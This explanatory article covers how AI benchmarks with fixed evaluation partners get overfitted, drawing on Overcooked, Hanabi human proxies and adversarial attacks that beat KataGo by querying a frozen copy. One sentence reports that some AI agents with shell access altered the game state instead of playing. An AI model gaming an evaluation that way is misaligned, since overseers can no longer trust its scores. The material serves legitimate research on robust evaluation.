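# Hidden evaluation partners and pre-registered submissions in public AI benchmarks

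## How a benchmark with fixed partners can be overfitted

A benchmark is a standard test that compares artificial intelligence systems by giving them the same tasks and scoring them the same way. Most benchmarks test a system alone, as it answers questions or writes code. Cooperative benchmarks test how well an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, works with others. The organisers therefore supply an evaluation partner, another agent that every submitted agent must play with, and the team's result becomes the submitted agent's score.

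A benchmark's fixed partners are part of the test, like the questions in an exam. Developers who can study these partners can fit their agents to the partners' habits and earn scores that do not carry over to other partners, which is a form of overfitting. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for the card game Hanabi that keeps its partners on a server to prevent this, and makes entrants register before playing a limited number of games. Organisers of other benchmarks have hidden games or exam questions, capped the number of attempts, or asked for a record of planned trials. Which measure helps depends on what inflated the scores.

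### Policies and conventions

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's policy as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. A fixed policy can therefore still respond to a partner, because the agent's observations include the partner's moves.

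A common way to train a cooperative policy is self-play. Copies of one agent play together, and the training procedure makes the moves that led to good joint results more likely. The term also names a score, the average result of such a team. Cross-play puts together agents that trained separately. For a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two agents as an average over both seatings:

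XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [J(π₁, π₂) + J(π₂, π₁)]

Here J(x, y) is the expected score when policy x takes the first seat and policy y the second. A high self-play average with a much lower cross-play average indicates that an agent relies on private habits.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how such habits arise with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and they earn a point only if they pull the same one. Copies of an agent in self-play can settle on the seventh lever, for example, and score 1 every time. Two strangers facing unmarked levers can only choose at random, so they score 0.1 on average. The agent's choice is a convention, like driving on the left, which works perfectly among those who share it but which an outsider has no reason to guess.

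If one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, strangers should both pull that one, because it is the only lever they can tell apart from the rest. Choosing at random among the other nine would average only about 0.11. Self-play training that looks for the highest joint score would choose one of those nine anyway, because 1 is more than 0.9. So even in a game this small, the best policy for playing with copies of oneself can differ from the best policy for playing with strangers.

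Agents that can talk have the same problem. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes two language-model agents that each see part of a maze and must agree on a path. One writes positions as (row, column), and the other reads them as (column, row). The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so at first neither agent has any sign of the mismatch.

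Researchers study cooperation with strangers under two names, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination, of which the first is broader. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) characterise ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: the agent had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they work, and all of them share a common objective. Their example is drop-in soccer, where some or all of the players on a side have never met. In zero-shot coordination, in Hu and colleagues' strict sense, independent designers agree only on a training method, each trains an agent alone, and the agents must then cooperate at their first meeting. Usage varies, though, and Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives the same reward. A benchmark of cooperation with people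 belongs under ad hoc teamwork, since people did not learn to play by the developer's algorithm.

### Choosing the partner

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a procedure for deciding which of two agents is the better teammate. The tester draws a task from a range of tasks and a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, then removes one member at random. Each candidate in turn takes the empty place, and the tester records the team's score. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total wins, but only "over the set of possible teammates A", so a different pool may produce a different winner.

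People are the natural test partners for an agent meant to work with people, but they are expensive, and no two groups of volunteers are the same, so a later team cannot repeat an earlier team's test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the substitutes in *ZSC-Eval*. Agents trained by self-play take little work to produce, but they tend to resemble the partners that developers already train with. Hand-written specialists can be varied and realistic, but they take a lot of work for each new game. A human proxy, which is an evaluation partner trained on records of human play, falls between the two. Developers usually start building one with behavioural cloning, which uses supervised training to produce a policy that copies the moves people made in the recorded situations. Wang and colleagues warn that such proxies vary less than people do and may not behave quite like them.

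If a benchmark supplies no partners and the submitted agents play each other instead, an agent's score depends on who else entered. Wang and colleagues add that the score can favour an agent that happened to train with partners similar to the other entries.

Once the organisers have picked a partner with a fixed policy π, the best response to that partner is the policy that scores highest with it: BR(π) = arg max J(π′, π), where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that the submitted agent might use. Finding a best response is much easier than learning to cooperate in general. Because the partner's behaviour no longer changes, the learner can treat it as part of the game, like the rules or the deck of cards, and use standard single-agent training methods.

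### A benchmark that picks the wrong winner

Suppose two players in a game each use convention A or B, and score 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. 60% of people use A and 40% use B. The benchmark has one evaluation partner, which uses A.

One developer submits an agent that always uses convention A. Another submits an agent that uses the opening of the game to find out which convention its partner follows, then adopts it. This check takes time and lowers the agent's score by a tenth of a point with any partner.

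| Agent | With the test partner | With people, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Checks first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The benchmark ranks the first agent highest, but people would be far better off with the second. The measurement is accurate. The first agent does score 1.0 with this partner and is a best response to it.

If checking lowers an agent's score by c, the fixed agent wins the benchmark whenever c is above 0, but it is the worse agent for people whenever c is below 0.4. The benchmark therefore ranks the two agents in the wrong order for any c between 0 and 0.4. A single partner is a fair test when nearly everyone behaves as it does. If 95% of people had used A, for example, the fixed agent would average 0.95 with them and deserve to rank above an agent that averages 0.9.

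Adding a second partner that uses B corrects the ranking. With the two partners weighted equally, the fixed agent's score drops to 0.5, while the checking agent's stays at 0.9. But if some people use a third convention, C, a developer who knows both test partners can still build an agent that tells A from B and fails with everyone else.

### Three ways to a score that is too high

A score is inflated if it is higher than the agent would earn with the partners the test is meant to represent. Scores can become inflated in three main ways, and different controls block different ones.

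If the organisers publish the partner, a developer can train the agent on the test itself by putting that partner into the training loop. Because A always works and checking lowers the score by a tenth of a point, training will remove the check from the agent's play. The same thing happens when the test is a published game or list of questions.

To control for this, the organisation that runs the test (the host) keeps the partner on its own machine. Entrants reach it through an API (application programming interface), a set of messages that lets their programs use the partner without having a copy of it. The host's server sends the entrant's agent a description of the game as the player would see it, the agent sends back a move, and the partner replies.

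Hosting the partner changes which agent a developer has reason to build. A developer who does not know the partner's convention, and assumes it is typical of people, expects the fixed agent to score 0.6 and the checking agent 0.9, and so has reason to submit the checking agent, which is also the better agent. But hiding an unrepresentative partner does not make it representative. The partner still uses A, so anyone who submits the fixed agent will still come first. Secrecy also fails to prevent overfitting if entrants can play unlimited games, because they can then train against the partner through the API, or record its moves and clone it.

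Suppose the partner is hidden and the game calls for ten conventions, each with two options and worth a tenth of a point. An entrant submits an agent with arbitrary choices, then changes one choice per submission and checks whether the score rises or falls. After eleven scores, the entrant knows all ten of the partner's conventions without having seen the partner. This is called adaptive overfitting, because the entrant uses earlier scores to choose later submissions, which become increasingly tailored to that particular test.

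Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe the practitioner and the test set as forming a closed feedback loop. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, stress that the problem remains even when the test set is hidden and none of it has leaked into training, because the scores carry information about it. Few developers would probe as methodically as the entrant above, but ordinary trial and error creates the same feedback loop. How much harm it does in practice is an empirical question.

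The direct remedy is to limit the number of runs. *MS MARCO* (2021), which describes a benchmark for search engines, explains that the hosts cap submissions because participants might otherwise try small variations "until they get lucky". A host can also reveal less with each reply. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that releases a new score only when it clearly beats the last one released. A limit on runs has to cover everyone who shares information, which is hard to arrange because separate groups read each other's results. *MS MARCO* points out that some of what they learn about "what works" may hold only for that sample of test queries.

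A laboratory can overfit the benchmark by publishing only the best of several trials, even if no one uses the scores to decide what to build. For example, a laboratory trains ten agents by the same method, changing only the random numbers used in training, then tests them all and reports the best score. Each agent has an even chance of settling on A or B. The probability that at least one settles on A, and so scores 1.0, is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9%. The published score will therefore almost certainly be 1.0, although the method averages 0.5 with this partner.

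Luck alone can produce a smaller version of the effect. If ten identical agents have a true average of 0.60, and the deal of the cards shifts each test result with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of the ten results will average about 0.65, even though no agent has improved.

Pre-registration is the control aimed at this route. Before a trial, the entrant records which agent will play and, ideally, how they will analyse the result. If readers find one published score and nine other registered trials with no published result, they know how to discount the score. This works only if the register is complete, so the host must refuse scored runs to anyone who has not registered. Limiting the number of runs also helps, because picking the best of two results inflates a score less than picking the best of ten. Registration does not address training against a published partner. An entrant can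 register an agent trained this way in full, test it once, report the result faithfully and still have an inflated score.

### Hidden games and hidden partners

Benchmarks with "held-out" material, which is kept out of training and used only for testing, may hold out quite different things. Leibo and colleagues build a test scenario from a substrate, which is the game's map, objects and rules, and a background population, which is the set of agents that the organisers place in it. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but those agents don't meet the background population until the test.

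In a held-out game, by contrast, the agent faces rules or levels it has not seen, perhaps with no partner at all. It must be able to work out the new game as it plays, because an ordinary policy is tied to the observations and actions of one game and may have no meaning in another.

An agent's skill in new games is a poor guide to its skill with new partners. The agent that always uses A may know its game perfectly and still fail with four people in ten, while an agent that is helpless in an unknown game may be an excellent partner in every game it knows. From the start, Stone and colleagues treated the range of tasks and the range of teammates as separate settings that a tester can widen independently.

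Hiding the test partners from developers does not guarantee that those partners will play in unfamiliar ways. If the organisers produce them by the same method that developers use for their training partners, the two groups will probably play alike, as Wang and colleagues caution.

### Inflation without cheating

None of the three routes requires dishonesty. When organisers publish a partner without restrictions, training with it is the obvious thing to do, and some benchmarks publish material for that purpose. Most people would regard improving an agent after a poor score as research. Choosing the best of several trained agents is also sensible if the aim is to have a good agent, and it becomes a problem only when readers take that agent's score as typical of the method.

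The selection can happen even when no single person does it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) observes that researchers draw on published work, which presumably reports only the best of the many models tested. A newcomer who builds on that work inherits choices that others made using the same test set, even if the newcomer runs only one test.

Cheating means breaking a rule or concealing something relevant, and it can inflate a score by any of these routes. But if the agent that always uses A scores 1.0 honestly, the score misleads a buyer just as much as if it had cheated, so banning cheating would leave much of the problem in place. Hosting, registration and limits on runs are practical because the host can apply them to every entrant without judging anyone's motives.

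## What agents gain from training against a known partner: Overcooked and Go

We can measure what a developer gains by having the test partner by training two agents with the same method, one with the test partner and one with a close imitation, and comparing their scores. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it. Each serving earns the pair 20 points.

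The experiment used five kitchen layouts. In Cramped Room, the players mainly have to keep out of each other's way, and in Coordination Ring, they have to move around the same loop. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for different jobs. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it.

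### Two models from one set of recordings

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of paid online workers playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games for each layout. They split each layout's games at random into two groups and used behavioural cloning to train a model on each group. The first, the training model, represented what a developer can learn about people in advance. They scored every agent on how well it played with the second, the test proxy, which stood in for a human partner.

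The researchers then treated the training model as part of the game environment and trained a new agent with it by reinforcement learning, which makes moves that lead to higher rewards more likely. They trained a "gold standard" agent the same way, but with the test proxy, the partner used for evaluation. This agent approximates a best response to the test proxy, so its score estimates the highest score any agent could get with that partner. (A best response can set the same kind of ceiling in Hanabi.) The gap between the two agents' scores estimates how much an agent gains by training with the test proxy instead of the training model.

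Carroll and colleagues plot the scores for each layout as bars without printing the values, but the overall order is clear. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the test proxy they struggled to match even a plain clone of human play. The agent trained with the training model did better, but still scored below the gold standard. The researchers attribute that gap to the differences between the two human models.

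The gap was much larger for a planner, a program that searches ahead for the best sequence of actions given a model of its partner. Planning was practical on only two layouts. The planner did well when its model was the test proxy itself. When it planned with the training model but played with the test proxy, the pair often got stuck repeating the same moves until the game ended, and earned little or nothing. The researchers had removed all randomness from both players to make planning feasible, which made such loops more likely. Even so, a model made from the other half of the same recordings was a poor substitute for the actual partner.

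It is less clear whether the gold-standard agent learned the proxy's conventions or simply had practice in the situations that the proxy tends to create. Carroll and colleagues similarly considered whether training with a clone helps because the clone's erratic play takes the agent into more varied situations, but they thought this unlikely. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) give this kind of explanation more weight. They trace most failures with new partners in Overcooked to situations that the agents had hardly met in training, and conclude that the original game is unsuitable as a benchmark of zero-shot coordination. Even if this explanation is right, the gold-standard agent's advantage would still be tied to one partner, since another partner would create other situations.

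### The same methods with people

Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the training model beat the self-play and population-trained agents on three layouts and roughly tied with the better of them on the other two. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, it and its human partners outscored pairs of people. It did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the training model was a very poor imitation of human play.

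The advantage was smaller with people than with the test proxy. The researchers suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy could not do. They also removed 41 games from their analysis, most because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

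The gold-standard agent never played with people, so the experiment measures how much an agent gains by training with the test partner, but not how much of that gain disappears with other partners. The closest evidence comes from Hanabi. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that a clone has no sensible reply to moves that people never made in its training data. A best response can discover odd moves that happen to make the clone play slightly better but may only confuse a person. The researchers' own agent, which favours moves people would make, outscored a plain best response to a clone when experts played repeatedly with both. It also had a better model of human play and looked ahead during games, so the human-like moves may not be the only reason it scored higher.

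Carroll and colleagues' agents are now outdated, but researchers still use their layouts and human proxies. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tested newer methods with real players and found that training on human data worked well, contrary to some earlier results. They also argue that a single proxy covers only some of the ways people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a person wants to make tomato soup and the agent spoils it by adding onions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents played with proxies and with 40 people. They generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well the participants knew the game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity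 to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) still reports scores with human proxies on the original five layouts.

Publishing a proxy lets others reproduce results, but it also lets them train with the proxy. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that cloned Overcooked players stand still most of the time, and that at least one other group dealt with this by deleting the "stay" action from its clone. Scores with different versions of the clone are then hard to compare. The researchers published their own clones so that others could reproduce the results, and Dizdarević and colleagues complain that proprietary partners hold back reproducible research.

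### Beating a frozen Go program

In a competitive game, the known partner is an opponent, and the developer looks for the policy that beats it most often. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained attackers for simulated physical contests solely by having them play a fixed victim. The attackers reliably won after less than 3% of the training steps the victim had needed, though their behaviour looked almost random.

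Those victims were not especially strong, so a better player might have been safe. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried the same idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

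The researchers froze KataGo and trained a new network, the adversary, by playing it against the frozen copy. The adversary started with random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

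The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took the equivalent of one V100 graphics processor running for about 20 days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

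When the researchers repeated the training against the patched version, they got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group that looks dead, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Its training took about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days, roughly 14% of the computation the researchers estimated for training KataGo.

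The adversary was weak against opponents other than KataGo. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as black and by 65.5 as white. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. Those win rates are higher than a top professional could expect, but a small fraction of its win rate against KataGo. The earlier, passing adversary became more specialised as it trained. Its win rate against an older version of KataGo fell to around 22%, while it kept beating the target version almost every time.

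A ranking based only on games against this frozen opponent would have put a beginner above the best players in the world, the same kind of error as in the two-convention example.

### What the defended versions achieved

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended versions, and it began to win again.

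In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest with later versions of KataGo. They also built their own defended version over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained an adversary to beat the resulting version. In every row of the table, the adversary trained against that version or its patched form.

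| Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |

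The 10% in the first row and the 14% above refer to the same attack. They differ because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The rise from 47% to 75% also depends on how each adversary was trained, so it does not mean that KataGo's defences were getting worse. The defences did make attacks harder. None of the later adversaries matched the original 97% at 4,096 visits, and one new attack on the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

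Replacing KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either. An adversary trained against that program won 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack is easy, but that none of their defences held against an attacker who could train a new attack against the defended program.

More recent work on other games has found similar results. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simply retraining the victims in the strategy game StarCraft II did not protect them well. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 versions of one attack, each with different training settings, and found that the settings that worked best against one defence did not carry over to the others. Attackers therefore do best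 when they can tune their attack on the agent they want to beat.

This suggests that a benchmark host should occasionally replace the partner, so that agents fitted to the old one lose their advantage. However, scores from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable.

### Why queries matter more than weights

KataGo's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, but Wang and colleagues did not give their adversary access to them. Instead, the adversary could query the network by submitting a position and getting back its assessment. It used queries to get KataGo's moves in about a million training games and to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. This was enough to find a weakness that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited in years of public use.

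The adversary also benefited from playing a frozen opponent. A trap that worked once would work again, so the adversary could keep learning about the same target with each game. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might be harder to beat if it updated itself while someone was trying to exploit it.

Access to the weights gives a further advantage. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), attackers that could observe the target's internal state as well as the game did better than attackers that saw only the game, both at the start of training and at the end. Tseng and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can also enter a copy of the opponent, which will win half its games against the original with no training. In a cooperative game, a copy of the partner would at least share its conventions. But copying has limits. In Overcooked, the plain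 clone of human play scored far below the gold standard.

The main danger in publishing a benchmark partner's weights is that anyone can then run the partner as often as they like. Unlimited games on a server pose much the same danger. A server reveals less than Wang and colleagues had, because it returns only the partner's moves in positions that come up in play. The 2019 attackers succeeded with little more than that, though in simpler contests than Go. If a host limits each entrant to a few thousand games, nobody can repeat a training run of a million games on its server.

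Limiting the number of games against a hidden partner doesn't prevent entrants from learning to exploit it if a similar agent is public. An expert Go player on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that someone else was running on a public server. Benchmark entrants could likewise find a hidden partner's weaknesses by training their own human proxy on public records of play and practicing against it, if the host built the partner from similar records by a similar method.

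Another reason to run the opponent on a separate machine is that some AI agents changed the state of the game instead of playing it. These agents had shell access, so they could run commands on the computer where the game was stored.

### How often entrants would do this

These experiments show that exploitation is possible and sometimes takes little computation. They don't show how often benchmark entrants do it, because the researchers set out to exploit a fixed policy and kept going until they succeeded. Carroll and colleagues trained the gold-standard agent openly, as a yardstick. An ordinary entrant may have neither the desire to exploit a policy nor 2,000 GPU-days to do it, although a smaller game needs far less computation and an entrant can overfit without meaning to.

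The size of the gain will also differ from game to game. In Go the adversary needs only one disastrous mistake from its opponent, whereas a cooperative agent needs its partner to play well throughout, and the partner's skill limits its score. In Overcooked, the gold-standard agent scored lower with the test proxy than self-play agents did with copies of themselves, because the proxy made human mistakes.

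To estimate how common the problem is, someone would have to test many real submissions with both the published partner and comparable partners their developers had never seen, and measure how far scores fall. An agent may suit one partner by chance, so a fall would not prove that an entrant had trained on the test partner. But if scores fell much further on benchmarks with published partners than on those with hidden ones, publication would be the likely cause.

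## The Hanabi human-AI challenge: building partners that play like people

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) uses hidden partners in Hanabi, a card game in which players work as a team and see everyone's cards except their own. The partners are four human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on records of human games, so the meaning of a score depends on how well the proxies imitate people.

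### The rules, and why strangers fail

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, so a perfect game earns 25. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses a token and identifies every card of one colour, or of one rank, in a teammate's hand. The team regains a token by discarding a card or playing a 5. It loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack. If the team loses its third life, the game ends with a score of zero, however many cards it had placed. Otherwise, the game ends when the stacks are complete or shortly after the deck runs out.

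The team has too few hints to describe every card in full, so experienced players infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose your partner tells you that one of your cards is red. You don't know its rank, so playing it could easily lose the team a life. But if your partner would only give that hint about a card that fits on the red stack, you can play it at once.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured how much players depend on such conventions. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and compared this with how often such plays failed. Some of the players were agents trained by off-belief learning (OBL), which trains agents in levels. Level 1 learns to interpret a partner's moves only by their literal content.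 Each higher level learns to interpret them as if the level below had made them, so it can pick up more conventions.

When level-5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the play had an average 41.1% chance of failing based on the literal content of the hints, but only 0.8% of these plays failed. With a level-1 partner, whose colour hints don't signal in the same way that a card is safe to play, 13.3% failed. The mixed pair averaged 19.33 points, less than two level-5 agents (24.16) or two level-1 agents (21.09).

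People have this problem too. In a 2022 study, Hu and colleagues paired experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, with 56 volunteers they had never met. The experts averaged 23.14 points with expert volunteers, 14.57 with intermediate players and 9.12 with beginners. Skill explains part of the drop, but the researchers also point out that experts are easier to predict because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions.

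One of these is the H-Group conventions, which players on the website hanab.live publish and teach. Under these conventions, players normally discard their oldest unhinted card, so a hint about that card can be a warning to keep it. A more advanced convention is the finesse. Suppose Anna hints at Chloe's red 2 before anyone has played the red 1. Ben, whose turn comes between theirs, works out that Anna must see the red 1 in his hand, so he plays his newest unhinted card. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 similar plays in two-player games between people. Based only on the literal content of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed.

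### Cloning the players

Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all by people using H-Group conventions. Players combine the techniques in these conventions in different ways, so the games cover a range of styles. Scores are mostly high, averaging 23.09 points with two players and 22.94 with three. The lowest scores are 1 and 2, so the collection contains no games in which the team lost all its lives. By comparison, the 425 two-player games that Fukushima and Puphal took from the same site averaged 18.52. The proxies therefore represent people who know the conventions and were playing fairly well.

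The researchers split each game into one record per player, containing only what that player could see and the moves they made. They used behavioural cloning to train an LSTM (long short-term memory) network on these records. An LSTM carries information from one turn to the next, which is necessary in Hanabi because a hint may matter many turns later. At each turn, the network gives every legal move a probability, and training raises the probability of the move the person chose. The researchers also shuffled the colours at random during training, since the rules treat all five the same.

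After each pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with a copy of itself, always making its most probable move. The researchers kept the version with the highest average score, so they selected for skill as well as imitation. They tried many network sizes and settings, and kept the two best clones for two-player games and the two best for three-player games.

These clones predicted human moves well but were unreliable over a whole game. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. In Hanabi, one mistake can lead to a situation missing from a clone's data, and three mistakes end the game.

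### Adding skill while keeping the conventions

To make the clones more reliable, Dizdarević and colleagues trained them further by self-play, for 5 billion time steps each. Ordinary self-play could have replaced the human conventions with private ones, so the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the clone. They call the method human-data-regularised independent proximal policy optimisation, or HDR-IPPO. It minimises this loss:

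L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO(θ) + λ · D_KL(π_BC(·|τ) ‖ π_HP(·|τ))

Here π_BC is the clone, which stays fixed, and π_HP is the proxy in training, which starts as a copy of the clone. θ is the proxy's weights, and τ is everything a player has seen and done so far in the game.

L_IPPO, the reinforcement-learning part, falls when the proxy becomes more likely to make moves that led to better scores than expected. "Proximal" refers to a limit that discourages large changes in any one update. "Independent" means that each player learns from its own view of the game and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

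D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the proxy's probabilities are from the clone's:

D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP) = Σₐ π_BC(a|τ) · log [π_BC(a|τ) / π_HP(a|τ)]

The sum runs over the possible moves a. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it becomes large when the proxy gives a very low probability to a move that the clone gives a high one. Suppose the clone would play a card with probability 0.9 and discard it with probability 0.1. If the proxy changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is only about 0.04. If it changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is about 1.76. The proxy can therefore adjust its play slightly with little penalty, but reversing what a hint means brings a large penalty that only a large gain in score can offset.

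The weight λ balances the two parts, from 0, where the clone has no further influence, to 1, where the score has none. The researchers used 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies, and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones, whose clones had much more room to improve.

Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the finished proxies can detect from a partner's earlier moves when it uses a different convention, even though their weights are fixed. That may be optimistic, because the proxies were trained first on games in which everyone used H-Group conventions and then only by playing with copies of themselves.

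### How the proxies compare with their clones

| | Two-player, first proxy | Two-player, second proxy | Three-player, first proxy | Three-player, second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-play score | 22.55 | 22.97 | 20.88 | 21.21 |
| Improvement over the clone | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Games scoring zero, clone | 11.42% | 17.70% | 75.82% | 66.02% |
| Games scoring zero, proxy | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.34% | 0.20% |
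| Perfect games, proxy | 23.86% | 29.66% | 2.76% | 3.88% |
| Human moves predicted correctly | 63% | 63% | 43% | 44% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the zero scores but made the proxies somewhat worse than the clones at imitating people. On games that neither had trained on, average accuracy in predicting the human move fell from 67% for the clones to 63% for the proxies with two players, and from 51% to 44% with three. The 63% is better than it may sound, because a position often allows several sensible moves. With two players, the human move was among the proxy's four most likely choices 95% of the time.

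The researchers also compared the proxies with people on two habits. The first was how much players know about a card when they play it, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (both colour and rank). The two-player proxies averaged 0.43 and 0.44, and people averaged 0.44. The second was how often players give a hint when they have a hint token available. The two-player proxies did so on 45% and 48% of turns, and people on 47%. The three-player figures were similarly close. These averages are a fairly weak test, since two groups could give hints equally often and mean different things by them.

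Dizdarević and colleagues went through one two-player game move by move and judged that the proxies followed H-Group conventions 88% of the time. They considered most of the errors human-like, such as applying a convention in the wrong situation. However, one proxy passed up three chances to play a blue 3 that its partner had already marked as playable.

### What happens without the penalty

The clearest evidence that the penalty preserves human conventions comes from training runs without it. With λ set to 0 and everything else unchanged, the agents soon forgot how to play well and recovered only slowly. The three-player agent trained this way averaged 3.99 with copies of itself and 6.93 with two human proxies. The clone it started from averaged only 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies, so training without the penalty had removed conventions that the clone followed.

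That agent was bad at the game in general, so its poor teamwork is hard to interpret. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they trained a new two-player clone, then improved it with different values of λ, using other training settings and 20 billion time steps.

| λ | Human moves predicted correctly | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Zero scores out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
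| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

This time, the agent trained without a penalty played competently with copies of itself, never scoring zero and averaging more than the clone's 19.53. But it predicted only half as many human moves as the clone, which got 67.4% right, and the two played badly together because the clone couldn't follow its way of playing. With a very strong penalty, the agent kept some of the clone's tendency to lose games. Dizdarević and colleagues chose intermediate values of λ, 0.2 and 0.3, for the two-player proxies.

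### No games with people

Dizdarević and colleagues never tested the proxies with human partners, which they acknowledge would be "the ultimate validation". Most of their checks use recorded human games or clones of the human players, and the game they reviewed move by move had proxies in both seats. Recorded games can't show how a person would react to an unusual move by the proxy, or how the proxy would respond to that person's next move. Testing with clones is also somewhat circular, because each proxy began as a clone trained on the same data.

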